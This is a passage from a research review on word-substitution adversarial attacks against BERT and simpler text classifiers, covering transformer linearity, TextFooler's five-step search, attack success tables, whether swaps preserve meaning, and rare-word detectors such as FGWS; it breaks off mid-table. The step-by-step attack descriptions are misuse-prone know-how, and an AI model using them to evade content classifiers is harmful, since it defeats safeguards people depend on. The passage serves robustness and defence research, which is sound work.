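Here $e(t_i)$ and $e(c)$ are the embedding vectors of the old and new words, and $\nabla_{e_i} F$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the vector at position $i$. The *HotFlip* attack (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses this kind of estimate, mainly to choose which characters to change and, in one experiment, to choose words.

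The success of such attacks is only modest evidence for linearity, because an estimate can be far off in size and still be useful. The attacker needs only a rough ranking of candidates and can test the best ones on the real model. *HotFlip* also predates BERT, so its original results come from earlier models.

For BERT, gradients can be a poor guide to the effect of changing a whole word. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of scoring how much each word of an IMDB review contributes to the classifier's output. One method, LIME, runs the classifier on many copies of the review with words removed and fits a linear model to the results. For BERT, gradients got 0.611 and LIME got 0.024 on a measure of how well the scores pick out the words that drive the prediction, where lower is better.

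The large gap suggests that the slope at a word's embedding is a poor predictor of the effect of removing the word. But LIME's explanation is also linear, and it ranked the words well. On this evidence, BERT is closer to linear in the presence or absence of whole words than in its embeddings. The comparison doesn't directly test *HotFlip*, which also uses the direction from a word to its replacement, information that a single importance score per word discards.

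### Linearity between layers

The most striking claim of linearity comes from Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They put the vectors entering a layer in one table, $X$, and those leaving it in another, $Y$. They centred both, scaled them to length 1, and computed

$$\text{linearity} = 1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y \rVert^2$$

where $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ are the scaled tables and $A$ is the best linear map between them. A perfect fit scores 1. They report scores of about 0.99 for GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM models, which are decoders, meaning that each token receives information only from earlier tokens.

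Much of this comes from the way each transformer layer adds its output to the vectors it receives. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the added part is small. If it were a tenth as long as the incoming vector, and no linear map could predict any of it, passing the input through unchanged would still give a linearity score of about 0.99. When the researchers subtracted the incoming vectors to test only what each layer adds, linearity fell considerably.

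Razzhigaev and colleagues also fine-tuned seven decoders on three text-classification tasks and one answer-scoring task. Linearity without the incoming vectors rose in every case, by 0.004 to 0.382. If the same happened in BERT, a fine-tuned classifier would be more linear than the pre-trained model it came from. They caution, however, that their results may not extend to encoders such as BERT.

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, directly measured how far BERT's feed-forward networks are from linear. They ran 10,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings through the smaller BERT model and collected nearly 900,000 token vectors. At each layer they fitted the best linear map from the feed-forward network's input to its output, which left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained. They concluded that BERT makes active use of the nonlinearity in these networks.

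Apart from the feed-forward networks, a BERT layer consists of weighted sums and rescalings. Mickus and colleagues show that each final vector is exactly the sum of four parts, which come from the token's own input vector, the attention steps, the feed-forward networks and the constants. The model is still not linear in the words, because the weights and scaling factors in the sum depend on the text. By the last layer, the token's own input vector accounts for only about 4.5% of the total, on a measure that combines length and direction.

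Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted exact linear maps to the feed-forward networks of three small decoders. The maps explained between 22% and 99.6% of the variance, sometimes with large jumps between neighbouring layers. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, number of layers and activation function, yet the maps explained 95% of the variance in GPT-2's second layer and 45% in Pythia-160m's. Whipp concludes that linearity depends on what a particular model learns rather than on its design. The linearity of GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence about BERT. Two BERT classifiers could conceivably differ too, although starting from the same pre-trained model makes large differences less likely.

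Whipp's study also shows that a poorly fitted linear map can make a nearly linear layer look strongly nonlinear. On that layer of GPT-2, a linear map explained only about 25% of the variance after 3,000 training steps, while the exact solution explained 95%. Mickus and colleagues avoided this problem by using least squares.

Layers that are each nearly linear do not together make a linear model. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports that the feed-forward networks in individual middle layers are nearly linear, and tests replacing twelve of them with linear maps. But the test retrains the remaining layers after each replacement, so those layers can compensate for some of the loss. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) describes replacing whole blocks of Mistral 7B, a larger decoder. Replacing only the last block did little harm, but over five successive replacements the fit fell from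 0.94 to 0.60. Each replacement changed the vectors reaching later blocks, so the linear maps no longer suited them.

This last result is a reason for caution about adversarial text. Researchers fit these maps to ordinary text, so the maps may be less accurate on the unusual combinations of words that an attacker looks for. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that in some layers of one OPT model, a few tokens had much larger errors than the rest. A high average fit can therefore hide the cases that an attacker would find.

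### Word order and shortcuts

Several findings suggest that BERT often relies on fairly simple word evidence. For example, in *Out of Order* (2020), Pham, Bui and colleagues randomly shuffled the words of inputs from GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes SST-2 and MNLI. BERT-based classifiers kept 75% to 90% of their correct predictions on many of the tasks.

A word-count model would keep all of them. But a classifier can ignore word order and still have strong interactions between words, for example if it predicts "positive" only when two particular words both occur. Insensitivity to shuffling therefore rules out nonlinear effects that depend on word order, but not interactions that depend only on which words occur.

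For entailment, much of the evidence concerns the datasets. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that a simple classifier without access to the premise can correctly label about 67% of SNLI pairs and 53% of MNLI pairs, compared with about a third by guessing. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits, such as using negative words in contradictions. A classifier trained on these pairs can therefore gain a good deal of accuracy from a weighted sum of hypothesis words, though this doesn't prove that BERT relies on one.

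McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested BERT's behaviour more directly in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). Their test set, HANS, contains pairs such as "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", where the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but does not follow from it. A BERT classifier trained on MNLI labelled most of these pairs as entailments. Counting how many hypothesis words also occur in the premise would lead to the same mistake. This shortcut isn't linear in the words of both sentences, because it depends on matches between them, but for a fixed premise it is close to linear in the words of the hypothesis. If BERT classifiers learn it from the same training data, they share the kind of weakness that the ensemble argument requires.

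### How attention makes words interact

Attention is the clearest source of interactions. Its weights add up to 1, so it averages information from the tokens, while a linear word-count model sums it. Leemann and colleagues use this to prove that a transformer without position information cannot represent a model that gives each word a fixed weight, apart from trivial cases. For example, if a text repeats a single word, the sum grows with each repetition but the average stays the same.

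They confirmed this on real models, which do use position information. They generated texts from ten words with known weights and drew the labels from a linear model. Transformers trained on these texts gave almost the same output however often "perfect" was repeated, while an ordinary two-layer network learned that the output rises linearly with the number of repetitions.

This proof is less relevant to word substitution because it depends on changing the length of the text. Swapping words keeps the length fixed, so an average is a sum divided by a constant. If the attention weights were all equal and the later steps linear, the swaps would not interact. Interactions arise when some words receive more attention than others.

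Leemann and colleagues propose a simple model of this, called SLALOM, which gives every word both a value $v$ and an importance. Writing the importance as a positive number $a$, the logit difference is

$$F(t) = \frac{\sum_i a(t_i)\,v(t_i)}{\sum_i a(t_i)}$$

As an invented example, let "witty" and "fun" each have importance 3 and value +2, and let "film" have importance 1 and value −1. The text "witty fun film" scores 11/7, or about 1.57. Replacing either "witty" or "fun" with a word that has the same importance and value as "film" lowers the score to 0.8, a change of −0.77. A linear model would predict a score of 0.03 after both swaps, but the actual score is −1, so the interaction is −1.03 and the label flips. After one strong word is replaced, the other has a larger share of the total importance, so replacing it too lowers the score by more. This nonlinearity makes the pair of swaps more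 damaging than it would be in a linear model.

Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a text and used SLALOM to predict how the classifier's output would change. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the best competing method, where the competitors used linear explanations, including LIME. Interactions of roughly this form therefore seem to matter in practice, although removing tokens differs from swapping them.

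The same study has some of the most relevant evidence for a shared linear component. On 100 IMDB reviews, the researchers compared the word scores that SLALOM extracted from each classifier with the weights of Naive Bayes, a linear model based on word counts. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, averaged 0.63 for BERT, 0.69 for DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and 0.62 for GPT-2. All three classifiers broadly match Naive Bayes on which words are favourable, but the correlations are well below 1, and the study did not test whether the classifiers differ from Naive Bayes in the same way.

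### Sensitivity of sentiment and entailment

Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, approached nonlinearity through the number of separate places where a change can flip the correct label. They divided a text $x$ into non-overlapping groups of words $P_1, \dots, P_k$. For each group, a language model proposed replacements that fit the rest of the text, and a strong classifier $f$ scored the results between −1 and 1. The block sensitivity is the largest total variance that any division gives:

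$$bs(f,x) = \max_{P_1, \dots, P_k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{Var}\big(f(X) \mid X \text{ agrees with } x \text{ outside } P_i\big)$$

In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the language model's proposed replacements for "funny" included "bleak" and "honest", and the predicted sentiment varied widely. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the surrounding words led the model to propose other favourable adjectives, and the predicted sentiment never changed. The total sensitivity was 1.88 for the first sentence and 0.93 for the second.

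Hahn and colleagues proved that a classifier which averages word vectors has a sensitivity of at most $2L^2C^2$, however long the text is, where $C$ is the maximum length of a word vector and $L$ is the largest factor by which the final step can magnify differences. Tasks with high sensitivity should therefore be hard for such classifiers. Across the tasks they tested, a classifier based on averaged word vectors did show smaller gains where sensitivity was higher (a correlation of −0.71), but they found no such association for RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT.

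Sentiment classification had low sensitivity on both MR and SST-2. RTE, an entailment dataset with two labels, had one of the highest sensitivities of the 15 tasks. One RTE pair has a premise about Steve Jobs resigning from Apple and the hypothesis "Steve Jobs worked for Apple". Hahn and colleagues found five separate groups of words in this pair, two in the premise and three in the hypothesis, where a change could flip the label, such as replacing "Apple" with "Google" in the hypothesis.

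RoBERTa supplied the labels, so some of this sensitivity could have come from its mistakes. When people labelled the altered texts instead, the estimates for RTE were somewhat lower, but the difference from SST-2 remained.

Sensitivity is only indirect evidence about interactions. Most of these changes alter the meaning, so the label should change and they are not adversarial examples. Many swaps can also flip a linear model's label when the text lies close to its boundary. The results support only the narrower conclusion that an accurate entailment classifier has to depart further from word counts than an accurate sentiment classifier. If the argument in *FireBERT* holds anywhere, it should hold better on MNLI than on IMDB.

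That departure does not necessarily make attacks harder. Mein and colleagues observe that changing one word often pushes an MNLI pair from "entailment" or "contradiction" to "neutral", while another random change is very unlikely to push it back. For entailment, this fits a rule that every part of the hypothesis must have support in the premise. Under such a rule, one unsupported word is enough to remove the label, and a second adds little. An attacker therefore needs only one change, even though the interaction between the two is positive and may be large.

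## Word-substitution attacks on BERT and on simpler models

The exact attack on a linear word-count model needs only the model's weight for each word. BERT has no fixed weight for each word, so an attacker has to search for swaps, and the outcome depends on how thorough the search is and which swaps it allows. Much of the evidence comes from TextFooler, a 2019 attack that researchers still use.

### How TextFooler works

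Jin and colleagues describe TextFooler's black-box search in five steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the correct label's score falls. If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in the new label's score.
2. Sort the words by this total, largest first, and drop stop words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the word at the top of the list, collect up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The vectors come from a set that its makers adjusted to bring synonyms together.
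4. Remove candidates that are a different part of speech. Insert each of the others into the text, and remove those that change the sentence too much according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns sentences into vectors.
5. Submit the remaining versions to the classifier. If any of them changes the label, keep the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise, keep the swap that most lowers the correct label's score and move on to the next word.

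The program never revisits a word. For a linear classifier with two labels, this loses almost nothing because swaps don't affect each other. Taking the worst replacement for each word eventually flips the label if any combination of the allowed swaps can. The search may change more words than necessary, because the effect of deleting a word doesn't show how harmful its replacements are. In BERT the swaps interact, so an untried combination might have worked. BERT's accuracy after TextFooler is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy against the best attack under the same rules.

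The ranking in the first two steps matters a lot. Jin and colleagues also ran a version of the attack that picked the words at random, but changed the same share of them and still chose the most harmful replacements. BERT's accuracy was then 68.3% on MR, compared with 11.5% under the full attack, and 59.2% on SNLI, compared with 4.0%.

Three other attacks recur in this literature. The genetic attack, from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), improves a population of altered texts over many rounds. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) summarises the other two. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms, and makes no further checks. BERT-Attack uses a pre-trained BERT model to generate 48 candidate words for each position, and requires a sentence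 similarity of only 0.2.

### The 2019 results

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test items from each dataset. For sentiment, they compared BERT with WordCNN, a convolutional network that processes windows of three to five words, and WordLSTM, a recurrent network. For entailment, they compared it with InferSent and ESIM, two recurrent models that predate BERT. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the matched part of MNLI and the second is for the mismatched part.

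| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | WordCNN | 89.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 524 |
| IMDB | WordLSTM | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 666 |
| IMDB | BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| MR | WordCNN | 78.0% | 2.8% | 14.3% | 123 |
| MR | WordLSTM | 80.7% | 3.1% | 14.9% | 126 |
| MR | BERT | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| SNLI | InferSent | 84.3% | 3.5% | 18.0% | 57 |
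| SNLI | ESIM | 86.5% | 5.1% | 18.1% | 58 |
| SNLI | BERT | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MNLI | InferSent | 70.9 / 69.6% | 6.7 / 6.9% | 13.8 / 14.6% | 70 / 83 |
| MNLI | ESIM | 77.6 / 75.8% | 7.7 / 7.3% | 14.5 / 14.6% | 72 / 87 |
| MNLI | BERT | 85.1 / 82.1% | 9.6 / 8.3% | 15.2 / 14.6% | 78 / 86 |

BERT withstands the attack better than the older networks on sentiment classification. On IMDB, BERT still correctly labelled 15% of the reviews it had originally got right, while the other two classifiers correctly labelled almost none of theirs. To fool BERT, the attack also had to change about 13 words of an average review, compared with seven or eight for WordCNN, and needed twice as many queries.

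On entailment, this advantage almost disappears. BERT kept 4.5% of its originally correct answers on SNLI, less than ESIM's 5.9%. The SNLI attacks needed to change about one and a half words per hypothesis. On matched MNLI, BERT kept 11.3%, compared with 9.9% for ESIM and 9.4% for InferSent. An accurate entailment classifier can't rely on word counts as much as a sentiment classifier can, so if nonlinearity protected BERT, its advantage should have been larger on entailment, not smaller.

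Jin and colleagues note that more accurate models are generally harder to attack. This, rather than linearity, could explain BERT's lead on sentiment, although SNLI is an exception. BERT also differs from the older networks in its pre-training and size. None of the five classifiers is linear, so the table cannot show whether BERT is more robust than a linear model.

### Tests that include a linear model

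In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) attacked naive Bayes, which is a linear classifier, and three kinds of neural network. At each step, their program tries every allowed one-word change to several versions of the text and keeps the most harmful results. An allowed change must keep the average word vector close to the original's, and the new text must be about as probable as the original under a language model. The attack replaced about 10% of the words on average.

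| Data | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Word-level CNN | Character-level CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam e-mails | 97.1% → 15.1% | 99.1% → 39.8% | 99.7% → 64.5% | not tested |
| Yelp reviews | 88.0% → 44.5% | 94.7% → 33.2% | 94.2% → 34.5% | 94.9% → 49.8% |
| Real and fake news | 90.7% → 51.0% | 93.1% → 30.0% | 96.0% → 79.6% | 93.4% → 11.0% |

Naive Bayes was clearly the weakest on spam, but it beat two of the three neural networks on Yelp and on news. One possible reason is that this version of naive Bayes records only whether a word occurs in a text, not how often. If a review contains "great" twice, the attack has to replace both to remove the evidence for "positive".

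Kuleshov and colleagues also attacked classifiers that distinguish real mouse genes from scrambled ones. The attack substituted different spellings of the same genetic instruction, so the meaning was certain to stay the same. Accuracy fell below 9% for naive Bayes, an LSTM and a CNN. The attack replaced about 5% of the letters to fool naive Bayes and 9 to 10% to fool the networks, which suggests that the linear model was somewhat easier to attack.

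*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) reports a more consistent ordering. Its attack fooled logistic regression on 92.7% of MR texts and 95.2% of IMDB reviews, a CNN on 85.1% and 90.5%, and an LSTM on 80.2% and 86.7%. But the attack had full access to each model and mixed word swaps with deliberate misspellings such as "fo0lish". A misspelled word is missing from the classifier's vocabulary, so for a word-count model, misspelling a word has the same effect as deleting it, which is different from replacing it with a harmful near-synonym.

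Success rates on IMDB also differ less between logistic regression and the LSTM than between attacks. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, TextFooler fooled an LSTM on 99.7% of IMDB reviews, while *TextBugger* reports 86.7% for its own LSTM. The LSTMs were not identical, but a stronger search might well have removed most of the difference between the linear and neural classifiers.

Neither study of linear models included BERT. The LSTM appears in both studies and in the 2019 results, but we can't use it to rank logistic regression as weaker than the LSTM and the LSTM as weaker than BERT, because the attacks and datasets differ, and on Yelp the LSTM did worse than naive Bayes. A comparison would need logistic regression and BERT trained on the same texts, with the same candidate words and limits for the attacker. The exact attack could then find the best swaps against logistic regression, but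 the search against BERT would still be approximate.

### Chance correlations and rare words

Kuleshov and colleagues explain adversarial text by chance patterns in the training data, without appealing to the model's linearity. A vocabulary contains thousands of words unrelated to the label, and in a finite training set some of them will appear more often under one label. Suppose "definitely" is common in positive reviews and "certainly" is not. An attacker can then replace "certainly" with "definitely" and push the score towards "positive" without changing the meaning.

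They estimate how many such words there are. Suppose $V$ words carry no information, each occurs in a text with probability at most $p$, and there are $D$ training texts. For a word to count as spurious, the logarithm of the ratio between its frequencies under the two labels must exceed a threshold $\gamma$. The expected number of spurious words is then at least

$$V\left(1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)$$

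where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 training texts, 10,000 uninformative words that each occur in one text in a thousand, and $\gamma = 0.5$, $\sigma$ is about 0.32. At least 570 of the words would then appear more than 1.6 times as often under one particular label by pure chance. Rarer words have a larger $\sigma$, so more of them are spurious.

In naive Bayes, these chance frequencies are the weights. For neural networks, Kuleshov and colleagues have to assume that training picks them up.

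Figures from Hauser and colleagues make that assumption plausible for BERT. They fine-tuned BERT on Yelp reviews and on AG News, a collection of news items in four topics, and compared how often the words that attacks removed and their replacements occurred in the training data. For TextFooler on AG News, the median was 736 occurrences for removed words and 18 for replacements. On Yelp, the medians were 4,240 and 19.

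The words TextFooler removed were usually good evidence for the correct label. On AG News, which has four topics, 67% of them had their highest relative frequency under the correct topic, compared with 25% of the replacements, the rate expected by chance. TextFooler therefore mostly replaces informative words with rare ones that favour no particular topic. For PWWS, the share of replacements most frequent under the correct topic was only 16%, which is below chance. Hauser and colleagues remark that nobody would be surprised if such swaps fooled a word-count model.

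This is some of the best evidence that single-word effects matter to BERT, whatever else it computes from context. It also matters for ensembles, because classifiers trained on the same texts can all learn the same chance correlations and have the same few training examples of the rare words.

### Do the swaps preserve meaning?

All the results so far depend on the assumption that a person would give the altered text the same label as the original. Jin and colleagues asked two judges to check 100 MR texts altered to fool WordLSTM and 100 SNLI pairs altered to fool BERT. The judges' labels for the original and altered versions agreed for 92% of the MR texts and 85% of the SNLI pairs. They rated the grammar of the altered versions at 4.01 out of 5 on MR and 4.27 on SNLI, about 0.2 below the originals.

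Hauser and colleagues asked about individual swaps and reached a far less favourable conclusion. For each of four attacks, they showed crowd workers 100 swaps as bare word pairs and another 100 with some of the surrounding text. The workers rated from 1 to 7 whether each swap preserved the meaning. TextFooler did best, but even with context only 24% of its swaps averaged above 5 ("somewhat agree"). The share was 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE, a relative of BERT-Attack.

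From these ratings they estimated how many successful attacks were valid. They counted an attack as valid only if every swap in it was. If a proportion $q$ of swaps is valid and an attack makes $i$ swaps with probability $p(i)$, then

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\,q^i$$

With $q = 0.24$, an attack with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two swaps about 6%, and one with three about 1%. Averaging over the actual numbers of swaps gives a validity rate of around 4% for TextFooler's successful attacks and around 1% for BAE's. The widely repeated claim that 96% to 99% of attacks do not preserve meaning comes from this calculation, which is based on ratings of single swaps. Nobody rated whole altered texts in this study.

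The formula treats swaps as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate too generous, because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes. The estimate could also be too harsh. If good swaps tend to occur in the same texts, more attacks consist entirely of good swaps than the formula predicts.

A larger issue is that Hauser and colleagues require every swap to preserve meaning, whereas an adversarial example only needs to keep the same correct label. A review with three clumsy substitutions can still be obviously negative. The two human studies are therefore compatible, because most of TextFooler's swaps may be poor synonyms even though most of the altered film reviews keep their label. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people who compare two long texts overlook small changes, which would make Jin and colleagues' similarity ratings too high. This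 objection applies less to Jin and colleagues' label test, in which the judges classified the texts without having to compare them.

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS made to fool a BERT classifier on AG News. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense it had in the text. Another 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense. For instance, "commend" could replace "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", but WordNet also lists "urge" and "advocate" as synonyms for another sense of "recommend".

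TextFooler takes its candidates from word vectors, and even fewer of them are synonyms. Of the 30 words nearest to a replaced word, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense, and 27 had no relation to the original that Chiang and Lee could classify. They did not ask people to rate these 27. WordNet is a strict standard, and a word outside its lists can still be an acceptable replacement in a film review.

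The filters meant to catch bad swaps don't work well either. Chiang and Lee found that word-vector similarity is barely different for synonyms of the right sense and synonyms of a wrong one. It is often higher for other forms of the same word, such as a verb in the wrong tense. Sentence-encoder similarity is about the same for antonyms as for synonyms, and it stayed above roughly 0.80 even after they replaced up to ten words of a news item with random common words.

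TextFooler also applies its sentence filter leniently. Hauser and colleagues point out that it compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so the text can drift a long way in small steps. When they made it compare with the original, at the same threshold, its success rate against BERT fell from 84.99% to 24.95% on AG News and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp. Raising the thresholds to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences reduced the rates further, to 7.51% and 11.09%. Their version of TextFooler accepted words with a similarity of 0.5, while the original paper gives 0.7. But with the stricter word threshold and a slightly looser sentence threshold, the success rates were still only 22.52% on AG News and 42.59% on Yelp.

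Correcting that one comparison raises BERT's accuracy on AG News from about 14% to 71%, with no change to the classifier. This 57-point increase is about four times the difference between BERT and WordCNN on IMDB in 2019. Claims about BERT's fragility therefore mean little unless they specify the attacker's rules.

The ranking of classifiers is less certain too. Under the lenient rules, every classifier in the 2019 comparison ended up between 0% and 14%, which leaves little room for differences. Stricter rules might reveal a larger advantage for BERT, or show that its advantage depended on swaps that changed the meaning. Hauser and colleagues ran the stricter attacks only on BERT, so their results can't show which is true. Stricter thresholds also don't guarantee better attacks. Chiang and Lee found that a variant of TextFooler with higher thresholds and a grammar checker often just put verbs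 into the wrong form. When they deliberately introduced an average of 4.37 verb errors per news item, the checker reported only 0.97 errors.

The validity problem is probably worse for entailment, since changing one word can change the correct label. Jin and colleagues' judges disagreed on 15% of the SNLI pairs. Some of that is ordinary disagreement about entailment labels, but BERT's 4.0% accuracy on SNLI under attack must reflect some pairs that were counted as errors even though BERT's new answer was right.

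### Tests since 2024

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, tested 20 publicly available classifiers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Across six attacks and four datasets, the average attack success rate was 52.70%. Further fine-tuning of BERT-type models raised this rate by an average of 12.60%, while models based on Electra, a different encoder, tended to become more robust. Of the texts that fooled a model before further fine-tuning, 71.3% also fooled the fine-tuned model.

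A newer comparison, *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025), is hard to interpret. It reports that TextFooler succeeded against BERT in 93.75% of attempts on SST-2, while no attack succeeded against RoBERTa or Flan-T5, a model that generates text. But before the attack, the BERT classifier got only 48 of 100 sentences right, worse than guessing between two labels, and Flan-T5's accuracy was only 35%. The RoBERTa result comes from seven attempts with BERT-Attack, and seven failures in a row are quite possible even if the true success rate is as high as a third.

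Researchers still use the older attacks to test new defences. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) evaluates a defence with four attacks, including the genetic attack and PWWS, and uses TextFooler for its tests on BERT. Any flaws in those attacks' synonyms will therefore affect its results too. The Flan-T5 result is weak evidence about large language models used as classifiers, because that model has only 250 million parameters, about twice as many as the smaller BERT.

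## Where adversarial texts lie

The 2013 description of adversarial examples as low-probability pockets came from images. For text, "low probability" can mean several things, three of which are measurable:

- Random synonym swaps seldom change the classifier's label, although a search finds swaps that do.
- Adversarial texts are improbable as language, because they contain rare words or odd combinations of words.
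- BERT's vectors for adversarial texts lie away from its vectors for natural texts.

Changes that flip the label can be rare, a text can be improbable as language, and its vector can lie where few others do. Each can be true without the others. An eight-word hypothesis with ten replacements per word has 80 possible one-word changes. If two of them flip the label, a random change succeeds 2.5% of the time, but an attacker who tries all 80 always succeeds. Both versions that flip the label could be ordinary English. Conversely, a film review that contains "odoriferous" is improbable as language, but the classifier may still label it correctly. The vectors depend on the classifier as well as the text. A natural review that mixes praise and criticism could get a vector halfway between the typical positive and negative ones, where few other reviews lie.

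### Random and searched swaps

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, compared two synonym-substitution attacks on three sentiment classifiers. Both attacks pick words at random and can replace up to a fifth of the words. The random attack replaces each word with a random WordNet synonym, while the "prioritized" attack uses whichever synonym hurts the prediction most.

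| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy before | Random | Prioritized | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 93.4% | 87.3% | 41.5% | 47.7% | 41.0% |
| IMDB | CNN | 86.0% | 73.0% | 14.0% | 10.7% | 10.2% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 83.1% | 64.7% | 3.2% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 94.9% | 87.2% | 68.9% | 40.8% | 57.4% |
| SST-2 | CNN | 84.0% | 71.8% | 50.3% | 19.6% | 28.1% |
| SST-2 | LSTM | 85.2% | 73.4% | 48.5% | 21.3% | 28.6% |

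Random swaps fooled RoBERTa on about 7% of the IMDB reviews and 8% of the SST-2 sentences that it had classified correctly. PWWS fooled it on about 56% and 40%, respectively. Combinations of synonyms that fool RoBERTa therefore exist near many of these texts, but a single random draw seldom produces one. The older networks were more sensitive to random swaps, which fooled the LSTM on about 22% of IMDB reviews.

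Pockets would explain this result, but so would a flat boundary, because random changes mostly cancel out, as noise did on MNIST. Suppose someone changes 40 words of a review, and each change moves a linear classifier's score up or down by 0.1. If the directions are random, the score typically moves by 0.1 × √40, or about 0.6. If an attacker always picks a replacement that lowers the score, it falls by 4. A review whose correct label leads by 3 would almost always be classified correctly after random changes but never after the attacker's search, even though a linear classifier has no pockets.

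The prioritized attack's results on IMDB fit this explanation. The attack chose which words to replace at random, yet it reduced RoBERTa's accuracy almost as far as PWWS did. In a long review, the choice of synonyms apparently matters much more than the choice of words to replace. SST-2 sentences have fewer words to change, and the prioritized attack was clearly weaker there than the genetic attack and PWWS.

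### The neighbours of "extra"

*FireBERT* examines one adversarial example in more detail, the MNLI pair whose label changes from "entailment" to "neutral" when "additive" replaces "extra". Mein and colleagues tried neighbouring words in the same position and plotted the label BERT gave each version. The nearest neighbours of "extra" all kept the label "entailment", and "additive" was one of only two words that led to "neutral". Averaging over the neighbourhood would therefore give the right answer, which is the idea behind their voting classifiers.

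Mein and colleagues call this single example "particularly benign" and chose it to show how their classifiers work, so we can't infer from it how often adversarial words are this isolated. The plot also varies only one position, while TextFooler can change several.

They acknowledge that many MNLI pairs behave differently, since a second random swap seldom undoes a flip to "neutral". For these pairs, the misclassified region must be broad, at least in the directions that synonym swaps can reach.

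Mein and colleagues also plotted the labels after adding random noise to the embedding vectors of "extra" and "additive". With a standard deviation of 0.25, many points around both words had the wrong label, and at small distances the wrong label was sometimes the more common one. They report that the wrong label is confined to small pockets once the noise is large enough, so whether a region counts as a pocket depends on how far from the word one samples. The plot is weak evidence about shape because it uses t-SNE, which flattens high-dimensional data into two dimensions and can distort distances and areas. Most of the sampled vectors also don't correspond to any actual word.

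### Rare words

Mozes and colleagues found that attacks consistently replace words with rarer ones, and built a detector called FGWS on this pattern. It replaces each rare word in a text with its most common synonym or near neighbour, then runs the classifier again. If the classifier's confidence in its original label falls by more than a set threshold, FGWS flags the text as adversarial.

In one example, the PWWS attack changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which switched RoBERTa's label from positive to negative. The FGWS detector changed "impertinent" back to "smart" and "odoriferous" back to "sweet". On IMDB, FGWS detected 76.4% of successful PWWS attacks and 81.5% of successful genetic attacks, and wrongly flagged 9.3% of unaltered reviews. The corresponding figures on SST-2 were 65.6%, 57.0% and 11.4%.

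Adversarial texts are improbable, but this may not be why they fool classifiers. Synonym swaps introduce rare words whether or not they fool the classifier, since most synonyms of a common word are less common. The random attack serves as a control. The typical word it removed occurred about 2,000 times in the IMDB training data, and the typical replacement about 80 times, counting only replacements that occur there at all. For PWWS, the numbers were about 1,000 and 150. Random swaps therefore reduced word frequency more than searched swaps did, but fooled RoBERTa far less often. SST-2 shows the same pattern.

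An attack also doesn't need rare words. The very rare attack words that Hauser and colleagues found came from TextFooler. On Yelp, the words that BERT-Attack removed had a median of 4,521 occurrences in the training data, and their replacements had a median of 3,398. BERT-Attack still fooled BERT in 93.47% of attempts, although few of its swaps preserve the meaning.

Rarity may still help attacks that have to use close synonyms. When Mozes and colleagues allowed only replacements as frequent as the original words, the attacks became substantially weaker. They point out that this rule also gives the attacker fewer candidates, so the result can't show whether rarity itself matters.

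### Improbable sentences

A language model can estimate the probability of a whole sentence rather than of single words. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) compares GPT-2, used this way, with FGWS and with the paper's own detector, which examines BERT's vectors. The table gives the results for BERT as AUC values. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random adversarial text a higher suspicion score than a random natural one, so 50% is no better than guessing. "Strict TextFooler" is a variant of TextFooler with stronger similarity requirements.

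| Dataset | Attack | GPT-2 probability | FGWS | BERT's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
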